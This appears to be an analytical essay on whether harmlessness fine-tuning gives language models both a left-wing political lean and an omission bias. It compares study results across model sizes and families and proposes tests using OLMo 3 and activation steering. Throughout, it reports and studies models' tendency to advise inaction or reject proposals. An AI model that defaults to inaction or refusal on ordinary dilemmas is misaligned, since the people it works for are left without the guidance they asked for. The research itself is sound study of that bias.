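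Training for harmlessness could therefore produce left-wing opinions and a preference for inaction in different ways. A model might support generous public services because raters liked compassionate answers, and advise against stepping in because raters disliked answers that endorsed a risky act. The two meanings of harmlessness conflict in the dilemma about legalising a practice that would benefit public health, where concern for the outcome favours legalisation but reluctance to endorse something risky favours the existing law.

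Cheung and colleagues suggest part of this explanation. According to Dolan, they think fine-tuning the models to be helpful and avoid harm could have led to their altruistic answers. If so, the same stage of training made the models both more altruistic and more passive. But altruism in their study meant things like saving water in a drought, which people on the left and the right can both support.

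Huang's results count against a simple version of the conjecture, in which training for harmlessness makes a model reject whatever a user proposes. With its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna leaned towards accepting proposals by 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, after Huang balanced out the effects of particular words and positions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.26 and 0.32 in two settings. Their developers presumably trained both models to avoid harm. But accepting a proposal is not the same as preferring action, so the results bear more on the "no" bias than on inaction.

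No published study seems to have measured both tendencies in the same model before and after fine-tuning. Cheung and colleagues studied inaction in Llama 3.1, while Faulborn and colleagues studied political lean in older models. Lee and colleagues leave the effect of training stages on omission bias to future research. The existing results show that fine-tuning can affect each tendency in some models, but not that one part of fine-tuning causes both.

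OLMo 3 would be a good model for a proper test because researchers can inspect and change its training data. They could give political questions and paired dilemmas to the base model, the chat model, and a second chat model fine-tuned without the material on harmlessness. Three explanations predict different results across these models.

| Explanation | Base model | Chat model | Chat model without harmlessness training |
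|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness training causes both tendencies | Neither | Both | Neither |
| Text causes left lean, harmlessness training causes inaction | Left lean only | Both | Left lean only |
| Fine-tuning makes existing tendencies easier to measure | Both, weakly | Both | Both |

A technique used by Gurgurov and colleagues could provide a test that takes less computation. They shifted chat models' political answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French without retraining the models. They first recorded the average activity for opposing kinds of answer in the attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different words. Then, while a model was answering, they pushed its activity in the direction of the difference between those averages.

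Researchers could push a model to the right in this way and then measure its omission rate. If the rate stayed the same, the two tendencies would appear to depend on different things inside the model. If it changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the push might also affect how firmly or coherently the model answers.

### Model size

Larger models were further left in all three families that Gurgurov and colleagues tested. The smaller Aya model's scores fell in several quadrants of the Political Compass, depending on the language, while nearly all of the larger model's scores clustered in the left-libertarian quadrant. The larger Llama 3.1 model was also clearly further left than the smaller one. In *Large Means Left*, Exler and colleagues reported that larger models leaned further left on the German voting questionnaire.

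Factors other than size also affect political lean. GPT-4 was close to the centre, even though it is presumably far larger than the other models Faulborn and colleagues tested. Comparisons within a model family are more informative because the models have more in common.

In OMIT, by contrast, the larger model had the lower rate of omission bias in each of three families. Two of the models in OMIT, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.1, also took the political test. From the smaller model to the larger, the omission rate fell by more than three quarters while the political answers moved left.

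Whatever differs between the two Llama models therefore did not strengthen or weaken both tendencies together. This counts against any theory that more harmlessness training always increases both, and it makes a model's left lean a poor guide to how often it will advise inaction. But the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and OMIT cannot separate a preference for inaction from a "no" bias.

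The "no" bias has no simple relationship with model size. Huang found that the strength of the bias across the ten models did not track scale or release date, and two flagship models in the Swiss referendum study rejected most proposals.

A single change could nevertheless make large models look both further left and less biased towards inaction. Huang describes a model's answers using three quantities. The first, θ, is the model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 to 1. The second, m, is how far the form of the question pulls the answer, and the third, s, is small when the model answers firmly. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the probability of choosing a given outcome is:

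- σ((θ + m) / s) when the form of the question favours that outcome
- σ((θ − m) / s) when it favours the opposite outcome

Huang used this equation to describe the effects of answer words and their order, and s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. The equation could also describe the pull of a default. The table shows what would happen if that pull stayed at 0.4 and only the firmness of the answers changed.

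| Stance (θ) | Firmness (s) | Chosen when it is the default (%) | Chosen when it is not (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 (hesitant) | 90 | 56 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 (firm) | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 (hesitant) | 82 | 38 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 (firm) | 100 | 2 | 98 |

When the stance is stronger than the pull of the default, as in the first two rows, a firmer model more often chooses the outcome it favours, and the default matters less. On political questions, the same firmness would turn a mild left-wing stance into a more extreme score. A larger model could then score further left and show less omission bias than a smaller one, even if both had the same underlying stances and the same pull toward the default.

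Some of the political results fit this explanation. In the larger Aya model, the scores for different languages were closer together, yet more of the differences were statistically significant. On the social axis, the number of language pairs that differed significantly rose from 28 to 53 out of 91. This suggests that the larger model's answers varied less from one phrasing of the instruction to another.

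The last two rows of the table show the opposite effect on close dilemmas. When a model's stance is weaker than the pull toward inaction, firmness makes it choose inaction almost every time. A large model could therefore have a low average omission rate and still nearly always choose inaction on the few dilemmas where its stance is weak. Researchers could check this by asking each pair of questions many times and looking at the results for each dilemma. If the explanation is right, omission bias will be spread across many dilemmas in a small model and concentrated in a few in a large one.
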